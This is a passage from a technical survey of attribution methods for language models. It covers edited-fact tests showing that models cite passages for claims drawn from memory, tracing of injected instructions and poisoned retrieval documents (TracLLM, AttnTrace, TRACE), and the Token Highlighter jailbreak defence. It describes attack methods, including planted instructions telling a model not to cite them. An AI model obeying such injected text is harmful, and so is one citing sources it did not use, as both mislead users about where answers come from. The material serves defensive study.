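Patching the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's citation depends heavily on a match between the name in the document and the same name in the question. The representation of the answer was not among those that most affected the citation, which suggests that the model might choose its citation in parallel with answering, without depending on the answer.

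The researchers could also change whether the model added a citation. Multiplying the outputs of the parts that encouraged citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening the parts that citation depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones.

The evidence for a separate process is weaker. Van Dort and Heuss didn't map the parts of the model that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap. The unrelated documents were also about other subjects, so the matching name and the supporting fact always appeared or disappeared together. Testing a document about Uganda that doesn't give its capital would help separate the effect of the name from that of the fact.

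### Replacing the fact itself

A more direct test is to change the fact in the passages and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this in four steps:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages, and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false value.
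3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, label the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original value, label the claim as coming from memory.

They discard a case if the new answer contains neither value. They also exclude any value that appears in the question, since the model could copy it from there. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, use the same kind of substitution to build 99,094 examples for training and testing models.

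In one example, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that year in its answer, which shows that it used the passages. In another, the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote the correct year, 1037, while citing two of those passages.

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers.

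| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

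The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, although the middle three were too close to rank. Model family mattered as much, since Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B. The four larger models cited passages for 89 to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the context. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had taken the fact from the passages.

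These rates are much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 12 to 57%, but the two tests measure different things. Planting words tests whether a citation moves to a passage that doesn't support the claim, while editing a fact tests whether the answer depends on the passages at all.

### How the edit affects the rate

The rate depends on how far the false value is from the true one.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
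|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a passage about the iPhone contains the date "1967", a model may be right to reject it. The protocol still labels the model's answer as coming from memory, although the model may have processed the passage and would have relied on a believable date. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and they think the smallest edits come closest to measuring where claims come from. On that basis, the best estimates are 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models they tested this way.

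On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four, possibly because the examples encouraged the model to cite. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

Sometimes a model gives the false value but objects to it. When the passages dated the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the year but added that the dates seemed too high. Qwen2.5-14B stated both values and objected in 140 cases, compared with 5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20%, so the comparison between large and small models depends partly on this choice.

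To check the labels, three annotators judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing how the protocol had classified them. When a majority of the annotators agreed on an answer, their verdict matched the protocol's label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the protocol attributed the claim to the context, while the annotators attributed it to the model's memory. Most of these answers repeated the false value while objecting to it.

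### The title that gave away the answer

An earlier version of the protocol edited the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" was edited to give the year as 2029, a model could take 2016 from the title, and the protocol would wrongly label the answer as recalled from memory. Human checkers found the problem in an earlier round, where it accounted for 15 of their 18 disagreements with the labels.

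| Model | Questions | Relative fall | Original rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 85% | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 69% | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 56% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 48% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 30% | 22.3% | 15.7% |

The corrected test edits the titles and excludes values that appear in the question, which roughly halved the rates for the two Qwen models on ASQA. The corrected figures for ELI5 and QAMPARI are rough estimates because they rest on only four and three claims from memory, respectively. Abbas and colleagues warn that any test that substitutes facts can have the same flaw. The mistake is especially easy to make because many retrieval systems attach a title to every passage.

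### Which scores separate memory from context

Editing facts requires generating a second answer for every claim. A score that could identify claims from the model's memory without a second answer would be more practical. Abbas and colleagues compared how well ten scores identified these claims, using AUROC (the AUC described earlier), where guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | What it compares | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
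|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The disputed token, with and without the whole context | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| Change in entropy | The disputed token, with and without the whole context | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| ConSens | The sentence, with and without the whole context | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Sentence likelihood | The sentence, with and without the whole context | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
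| Sufficiency | The claim when only selected text remains | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | The claim with each passage removed | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | The claim with each passage removed | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Necessity | The claim with selected text removed | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
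| TrustMargin | Likelihoods for memory and retrieved text | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

Sufficiency and necessity correspond to the two halves of SelfCite's reward. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v)$$

Suppose that, without the passages, a model gives each of four years a probability of 0.25, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the passages raise one year to 0.9 and leave 0.1 for another, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A model that already had those probabilities without the passages would show no change in entropy, which the detector would treat as a sign of memory.

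The disputed token is usually one of about a dozen in the sentence, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. But a deployed detector wouldn't know which token is disputed. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

#### Why checking for support fails

Entailment checking was no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim wherever the claim came from. This is convincing for ordinary documents but doesn't explain all their results. When they checked Qwen2.5-7B's citations against the edited passages, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the value in the cited passage, yet the entailment model gave those claims higher support on average than claims from the context. Comparing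 the numbers would have caught all 35, so the fault lies with the entailment model, which evidently failed to detect a wrong date in a passage about the right subject.

### Contribution and origin

The deletion scores were only slightly better than chance. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 ablations per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims.

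Deleting a passage shows how much it raises the probability of a claim (its contribution), but not whether the model took the claim from it (the claim's origin). Suppose a model gives "1937" a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.99 with it. The passage's leave-one-out score is log(0.99/0.9), or about 0.1. If we then change the date in the passage to 1967, the model might answer 1967 or still answer 1937. The original score is about 0.1 in either case, so it doesn't show which date the model would give.

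Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect context attribution to assign no source to a statement that comes from pre-training. Even if it does, a low score doesn't show that the statement came from pre-training, because a passage can also score low when the model already knows the fact or another passage repeats it. Removing the whole context avoids the problem of repeated facts, which may be one reason scores computed that way ranked higher.

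Trinh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different test. They fine-tuned models on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with three passages from that set and three from documents they hadn't trained on. They used the scores from four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to guess which passages came from the training set. The guesses were close to chance on all three models (the largest had 32 billion parameters), and the best result was 52%.

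This supports the distinction, but the labels record only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data. A model can still read a passage it has trained on, so the test doesn't show which source produced a particular answer.

#### Knowing a fact and using it

Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context has a related weakness. It shows whether the model could have answered from memory, but doesn't prove that it did. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without the passages and divided the claims by whether it could supply the original value.

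| Could the model answer without passages? | Claims | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 191 | 29 |
| No | 205 | 199 | 6 |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it already knew the fact, which explains why the entropy signal works at all. But it still followed the passages for 87% of the facts it knew. On the 220 claims about those known facts, the signal's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Readers would most want to know the source of these claims, because the model could have used either its memory or the passage.

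The entropy signal can also fail in the opposite situation, when the passages change the model's answer. In the earlier bridge example, the model gives 1936 a probability of 0.9 without the passages and gives 1937 the same probability with them. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the signal would point to memory even though the passages determined the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect the change.

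### Why flagging didn't pay

A company could use the best signal to flag suspicious citations for readers to check. But most claims come from the context, so even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector flags half of those and 10% of the rest. Then 41 flags are correct and about 92 are false, so the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 31%.

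Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. If missing a claim from memory costs $c$ times as much as a false flag, and the precision is $p$, the average gain per flag is

$$pc - (1 - p)$$

The gain is positive only if $p$ is greater than $1/(1 + c)$. If both kinds of error are equally serious ($c = 1$), more than half the flags must be correct. The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues report is 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B, so on ASQA flagging made the presentation of sources less accurate overall for every model.

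If a miss counts as much as three false flags, the required precision falls to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced total weighted errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by 3% or less for the other four models. Flagging could therefore make sense for medical or legal answers, where a false flag takes a few minutes to check. A company would first need to measure the rate on its own model and documents.

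### What the comparison leaves out

Abbas and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only on claims containing a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of ASQA answers qualified, but only 16.5% of ELI5 answers and 21.8% of QAMPARI answers did. The protocol can't test explanations or opinions, and models may treat names differently from dates. For every baseline except ContextCite, the researchers used their own version of the quantity that a published method computes.

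The scoring setup also makes it hard to compare deletion with the best signals. Those signals are measured at the disputed token by comparing outputs with and without the whole context, so they are also perturbation measurements, but they don't identify which passage mattered. The published results for leave-one-out and ContextCite don't isolate the disputed token. Both methods can score a single token, and doing so might narrow the gap.

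Abbas and colleagues didn't test MIRAGE or any other method that uses gradients, attention or other model internals. They found that the model's output probabilities carried almost no information about a claim's origin once the context was present. The model's internal states may carry more.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) give evidence that a model's hidden states differ depending on whether it took a name from the passage or from memory. They built prompts in which the model had only one possible source for the name. If the model already knew the name, they removed it from the passage, and if it didn't, they left the name in. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden states as input, to identify the source. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached an F1 of about 0.95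 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone doesn't explain the result.

On a separate test in which the context contradicted the model's memory, the probe's F1 fell to between 0.77 and 0.81. Brink and colleagues argue that such tests don't separate the source of an answer from the way a model resolves a conflict, an objection that also applies to edited-fact tests. When the context and the model's memory both contained the answer, their probe attributed 87% of answers to the context. But those cases have no independent label, so we can't check whether the probe was right. Each model also needs its own probe, and the probe doesn't identify which passage produced the answer.

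Researchers haven't run gradient methods on the same edited facts, so this test can't yet settle whether gradient or perturbation methods are better at finding where a claim came from. A plain gradient of the log-probability will probably struggle, since it shrinks once the passage has made the model confident, whether or not the model already knew the fact. Integrated gradients have a better chance, because their scores add up to the context's whole effect on the disputed token's log-probability when the baseline is a blank context. When Abbas and colleagues measured a similar change by removing the context, its AUROC was between 0.695 and 0.855. Integrated gradients would also divide that change among the passages, but, like removing the context, they would not cleanly separate what a model knows from what it used.

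## Planted-text tests: finding injected instructions and poisoned documents

In a planted-text test, the experimenter adds text that changes the answer, then checks whether an attribution method finds it. This can show which passage the answer came from, whereas editing a fact can show only that the answer came from the context.

Most of these tests copy one of two attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In knowledge corruption, an attacker adds false documents to the collection that a RAG system searches.

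The experimenter knows that the planted text caused the answer because the model rarely gives that answer otherwise. When Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM, their method for long contexts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer for 39–96% of questions with the planted text and 0–17% without it. The attacker's answers are also false, so the model is unlikely to produce them from parametric memory. Answers produced from memory were the main difficulty in the edited-fact tests.

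*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, classifies ContextCite and similar methods as traceback defences. Once someone suspects an output, these methods are used to search for the text responsible.

### ContextCite's injection test

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted one piece of text in each context and used ContextCite to rank the sentences. They kept only cases where the attack had worked.

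| Model | Planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Computer-optimised text | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Computer-optimised text | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The planted text reportedly ranked first more than 95% of the time. That figure holds only when all 133 cases are pooled, and about two thirds of them come from Llama-3-8B. The test also has no baselines, so a simpler method might have done as well.

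In one miss, a planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model did so but took most of its answer from the article, and ContextCite did not rank the instruction first. In another, the planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a place in New York State, and the model did refuse. ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right and the test's label was wrong.

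### How TracLLM searches a long context

TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, looks for the $K$ passages that contributed most to an output. It works from large groups of passages to single ones:

1. Divide the context in half repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, this gives eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the output.
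3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
5. Repeat until each of the $K$ groups is a single passage.

In this example, the search takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups, compared with 200 passages if each were scored separately. Later rounds are also faster because the discarded passages are no longer in the text. As with AttriBoT, the final scores therefore apply to a much shorter context than the original.

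TracLLM runs this search once with each of three scoring methods. The first gives the model one group alone and measures how likely the output is. The second is leave-one-out, and the third estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders. Each search returns $K$ passages. TracLLM then doubles the leave-one-out scores and gives each passage the highest score it received from any of the three methods.

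Wang and colleagues also changed how TracLLM averages contributions in its Shapley estimate. Suppose a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two passages, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. Each passage adds much more when the other is already present, so averaging over all orders lowers its score. TracLLM instead averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. In a test with five poisoned documents per question, this raised precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. The result is no longer a Shapley value, and a high score means that a passage mattered greatly in some combinations rather than on average.

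The search provably finds every responsible passage if three conditions hold. First, the model must produce the output either exactly when all of those passages are present or exactly when at least one is. Second, $K$ must be at least the number of responsible passages. Third, the Shapley values must be exact. Planted instructions can come close to meeting the first condition, but an answer that only becomes less likely as passages are removed doesn't meet it.

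### How the methods compared

For the prompt injection tests, Wang and colleagues used documents averaging 10,614 to 18,409 words, split them into 100-word passages and inserted the same instruction five times. For the knowledge corruption tests, they added five false documents per question to a large collection and retrieved 50 texts. Each method then returned five passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all planted passages that the method returned.

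The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue (prompt injection) and Natural Questions (knowledge corruption). Precision and recall were equal on Natural Questions.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | MuSiQue seconds | Natural Questions precision | Natural Questions seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
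| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

No method could reach perfect recall on MuSiQue, because some instructions fell across two passages and each method could name only five.

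Leave-one-out did badly because each instruction was repeated, so deleting one copy left four others in place. Repetition probably also hurt ContextCite, although it had 500 ablations here. On MuSiQue, the Shapley baseline was limited mainly by its budget of five random orders. With 20 orders, its precision rose to 0.95, but it took 1,876 seconds.

Asking the model for citations worked better with GPT-4o, whose precision on Natural Questions was 0.88, close to TracLLM's. When the false documents also contained instructions not to cite them, precision fell to 0.50. An investigator therefore can't rely on a model's own citations if the attacker can put text in its context.

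#### When one passage is enough

Scoring each passage on its own performed as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue and took about a hundredth of the time. This works because each copy of the injected instruction can make the model give the attacker's answer without the other copies.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried attacks that needed two planted passages to work together, using GPT-4o-mini. Scoring each passage on its own found only 14% of the planted passages in the prompt injection test and 36% in the knowledge corruption test, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. Someone who doesn't know how an attack works could try the quicker method of scoring passages individually first, then delete the passages it identifies and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, TracLLM may be worth the extra minutes.

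#### Why gradients did so badly

The gradient norm's precision was 0.06 on MuSiQue and 0.11 on Natural Questions. Random guessing would do roughly as well, since about 5% of the MuSiQue passages and 10% of the Natural Questions texts contained planted text. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts.

Length can't be the full explanation, because on the same MuSiQue documents the gradient norm's precision was 0.12 with Qwen-2-7B, 0.26 with Gemma-3-1B and 0.42 with GLM-4-9B. The last figure is less than half of TracLLM's 0.93 but far better than chance.

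Repetition is another possible cause, because gradients, like leave-one-out, can miss sources that duplicate one another. Summing the norms over whole 100-word passages may also have obscured the contribution of the few words that carried the instruction.

### Attention and repeated instructions

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with TracLLM's, repeated these tests in *AttnTrace* and added attention methods. They explain that repetition also lowers attention weights, because a head's weights must add up to 1. If $m$ tokens match the head's query equally well, none of them can receive a weight above $1/m$.

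AttnTrace reduces this competition by drawing 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the passages. Within each subset, it averages the attention on a passage's five highest-weighted tokens, then combines the results. On MuSiQue, its precision was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for AT2 and 0.77 for averaged attention. It took 22 seconds, about one-nineteenth as long as TracLLM. It was also more accurate than TracLLM on Natural Questions, at 0.96 compared with 0.89.

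AttnTrace also traced outputs from closed models by computing the attention weights on Llama 3.1 8B. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 60% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified reduced this to zero. A stand-in model works well here, probably because a planted instruction influences many models in much the same way. Models could differ more in how they use ordinary evidence.

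Even after a method identifies the right passage, someone has to find the planted words in it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) proposes a perturbation method that masks short spans within the retrieved passages and reruns the model. It needs only the model's text output. In tests with five kinds of attack and six models, it had the best overall balance between finding the planted characters and avoiding marking others.

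### TRACE: using gradients to find the attacker's answer

Gradients did much better in a different kind of test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose TRACE, which checks retrieved documents before the model answers. It adapts Token Highlighter, a gradient method for jailbreak prompts, and works in two phases:

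1. Take each document separately and compute the L2 gradient norm of every token for the fixed target "Yes, the answer is:". Ignore punctuation, common words and words from the question. Join neighbouring tokens among the top five into phrases, and keep the phrases that recur in enough documents.
2. Use each remaining phrase as the new target and compute the norms again. Raise an alarm if words from the phrase are among the top three tokens in enough documents.

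The words that trigger the alarm often reveal the false answer that the attacker wanted.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used one attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a language model writes several documents that all support the same false answer. With sensitive thresholds, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models, and the text it flagged usually included part of the false answer. With stricter thresholds, the false alarm rate fell below 10%. With an intermediate setting, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean questions, averaged over three models.

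If one question in a hundred is under attack, that setting produces about 15 false alarms for every real one. Chen and colleagues recommend using TRACE as a first screen, followed by a closer check. TRACE is fast enough for this because it takes about 1.2 seconds per question on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics, which asks a language model to judge the documents.

TRACE's accuracy depends heavily on how many documents are poisoned and how many the system retrieves:

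| Documents retrieved | Poisoned documents | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0% | 13.2% |

TRACE raised the alarm less often when one of five documents was poisoned than on clean questions. Looser thresholds increased detection to 68.4%, but the alarm included part of the attacker's answer only 7.6% of the time, so something else probably set off most of those alarms.

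TRACE also raises false alarms when clean documents agree. It did so 39% of the time on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. TRACE detects documents that push the model towards the same answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### Does the choice of target explain TRACE's success?

The gradient baseline in the TracLLM tests used the model's actual output as its target, while TRACE uses a generic opening instead. Chen and colleagues tried three other openings, including "Answer:" and "The answer is:". The detection rate stayed between 87.5% and 88.3%, and the false alarm rate between 13.2% and 13.6%.

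The exact wording of the target therefore hardly matters. But all four targets introduce an answer, so the experiment doesn't compare a generic target with the model's real output. TRACE's second phase also uses a specific phrase as its target, so avoiding specific targets probably isn't the main reason TRACE works.

Three other differences seem more important. The first is that TRACE scores each document separately, so copies of the same claim don't lower each other's scores. The fastest perturbation method was so accurate on TracLLM's benchmark because it also scored each passage by itself.

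The second is that TRACE uses only a few tokens per document and leaves out punctuation. When Chen and colleagues put punctuation back, false alarms rose from 13.2% to 73.1%. Punctuation evidently has large gradient norms, and the baseline in the TracLLM tests included those norms in every passage's score.

The third is repetition, which hurts leave-one-out but helps TRACE. In the published pseudocode, the first phase counts every document that contains a phrase, even if the phrase had a low gradient score there. Since PoisonedRAG's documents all promote one answer, a program that only looked for unusual phrases shared by the documents might catch many of the same attacks. Chen and colleagues' ablations changed the target, the excluded words and how tokens were joined, but kept the gradients, so they don't show how much the gradients add.

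The tasks also differ in difficulty. In the main TRACE test, all five documents were poisoned, and the method only had to decide whether something was wrong. In the TracLLM tests, each method had to pick out a few planted passages from between 50 and nearly 200. A fairer comparison would run the gradient method on each of those passages separately, drop the punctuation and keep only the top tokens. If its precision rose well above chance, the earlier result would be due to how the researchers applied gradients rather than to a general weakness of gradients.

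### From planted text to ordinary answers

An injected instruction usually has a strong effect on the answer by itself and contradicts what the model would otherwise write. The sources behind ordinary answers often have weaker effects. In the earlier deletion tests on news summaries, some statements had 11 relevant sentences, so a search that returns five passages would miss more than half of them. TracLLM could also discard a group early if the group contained only one weak source.

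A model can also draw ordinary answers partly from parametric memory. This is rarely possible with planted falsehoods, so tracing them to their source is weak evidence that a method can trace true answers.

In one of their more realistic tests, Wang and colleagues gave TracLLM the 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind a known error, in which Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza. Using Llama 3.1 8B, TracLLM correctly identified the joke comment that recommended glue. Nobody had planted the comment to test attribution, but it was still a single source with a very distinctive claim.

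For ordinary answers to Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini judged that TracLLM's top passage supported the answer 77% of the time. A passage can support an answer without having caused it, and some of the other 23% could be passages that did cause the answer because the answering model misread them.

In the most relevant test, Wang and colleagues placed three harmless statements in a long text, each giving part of the answer to a question, such as one of three recommended things to do in a city. TracLLM found 96% of the passages that contained them, and removing the passages it identified cut the model's accuracy from 73% to zero. This shows that TracLLM can find several causes at once, although each statement was the only source for its part of the answer. A harder version would repeat some statements in different words, include facts the model can state without the text, and vary how strongly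 each passage affects the answer. Running gradient and perturbation methods on the same examples would show which still work when the causes are weak or redundant.

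## Jailbreak prompts: highlighting and weakening influential words

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Unlike an injected instruction, a jailbreak comes from the user. It usually combines a harmful request with added text, such as a fictional scenario, that makes the model more likely to comply. A defender may want to detect a jailbreak, identify the words that make it work, or stop those words from working, and each task has its own tests.

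| Task | Output | Usual test | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A verdict on the whole prompt | Share of jailbreaks caught and of harmless prompts refused | Gradient Cuff, GradSafe |
| Location | A score for each word or sentence | Whether the scores pick out the text that matters | Token Highlighter, first stage |
| Weakening | An altered prompt for the model to answer | Share of jailbreaks that still work, and quality of harmless answers | Token Highlighter, second stage |

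### How Token Highlighter works

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that a model often begins its answer to a successful jailbreak by agreeing to help. Their method finds the words that make such an opening more or less likely, then weakens them. The AAAI conference version appeared in April 2025. The method has five steps:

1. Take a fixed agreeing reply $y$, by default "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
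2. Compute the affirmation loss, which is the negative log-probability of that reply given the prompt.
3. Score each prompt token by the L2 norm of its gradient.
4. Select the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the tokens.
5. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, and let the model answer the altered prompt.

If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the loss and the scores are

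$$L = -\log p(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n), \qquad \text{influence}(x_i) = \|\nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\|_2$$

The software supplies the reply $y$, so the model doesn't have to generate it. The fifth step, called soft removal, replaces each selected embedding $x_i$ with $\beta x_i$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, this step weakens ten tokens in a 40-token prompt. With $\beta = 0.3$, an embedding of (0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.15, −0.06). A $\beta$ of 1 would leave the prompt unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 0 would erase the content of the selected tokens.

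Since $\alpha$ is a fixed share, Token Highlighter weakens a quarter of every prompt, including harmless ones, and does not detect whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Like other gradient norms, the scores have no sign, so the selected tokens can include words that make agreement less likely, such as those that name the harm. Weakening these words could make the model more likely to answer.

### Results on Llama 2 and Vicuna

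Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, two small models from 2023. They turned 100 harmful requests into jailbreaks using six attack methods and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled unsafe. To check the effect on ordinary use, they ran the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

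| Defence | Vicuna, attack success | Vicuna, win rate | Llama 2, attack success | Llama 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| Soft removal of random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 77.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8% | 73.8% | 1.7% | 74.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 35.2% | 48.1% | 1.7% | 51.6% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 32.5% |

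SmoothLLM runs the model on many copies of the prompt with random characters changed and combines the responses. Semantic Smoothing does the same with summaries of the prompt. Both protect the model but greatly reduce the quality of its responses. For Gradient Cuff on Vicuna, the paper's main text gives 24.3%, but the results for the six attacks average 40.8%, which is the figure in the table.

Choosing tokens by gradient clearly helped on Vicuna, where soft removal of random tokens left the attack success rate at 55.0%. The attacks rarely worked on Llama 2 in the first place. Out of 600 attempts, about 11 succeeded against Token Highlighter and 18 against soft removal of random tokens. Nearly all the evidence that the gradients find the right words therefore comes from Vicuna.

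The defence also worked better against some attacks than others. On Vicuna, the success rate of a fixed handwritten template fell from 85% to 5%. The drop was smaller for PAIR (48% to 27%) and TAP (63% to 38%), which use a second model to rewrite the request in fluent language. The persuasive words may be harder to isolate when they are part of a coherent story.

#### Choosing the two settings

Hu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ for both models, with $\beta = 0.3$ for Vicuna and $0.5$ for Llama 2. Small changes to these settings made a large difference on Vicuna:

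| Share weakened ($\alpha$) | Multiplier ($\beta$) | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 8.0% | 58.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 9.7% | 46.4% |

With Llama 2's value of $\beta$, more than half the attacks on Vicuna would have succeeded. Settings that work well on one model may not work on another, so anyone using the defence has to tune it on their own model.

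#### Cost and adaptive attacks

Token Highlighter requires one forward and one backward pass in addition to generating the answer. In the same comparison, Hu and colleagues allowed Gradient Cuff, SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing about 50 model queries per prompt. In a later paper, they estimate that calculating the gradient doubles memory use, but their estimate includes gradients for the model's parameters, which the method doesn't need.

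Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attacks to Token Highlighter, since a defence may look strong only because the attacker doesn't know about it. An attack that optimises an added string gained about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2, while TAP gained 4 on Vicuna and 1 on Llama 2. These increases are small, but they did not adapt the other four attacks.

### Tests on newer models

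The same researchers later used Token Highlighter as a baseline for a new defence in *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025). They collected jailbreaks that had already worked, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100% on all four models.

| Model | Attack success with Token Highlighter | Win rate with it | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 76% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
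| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
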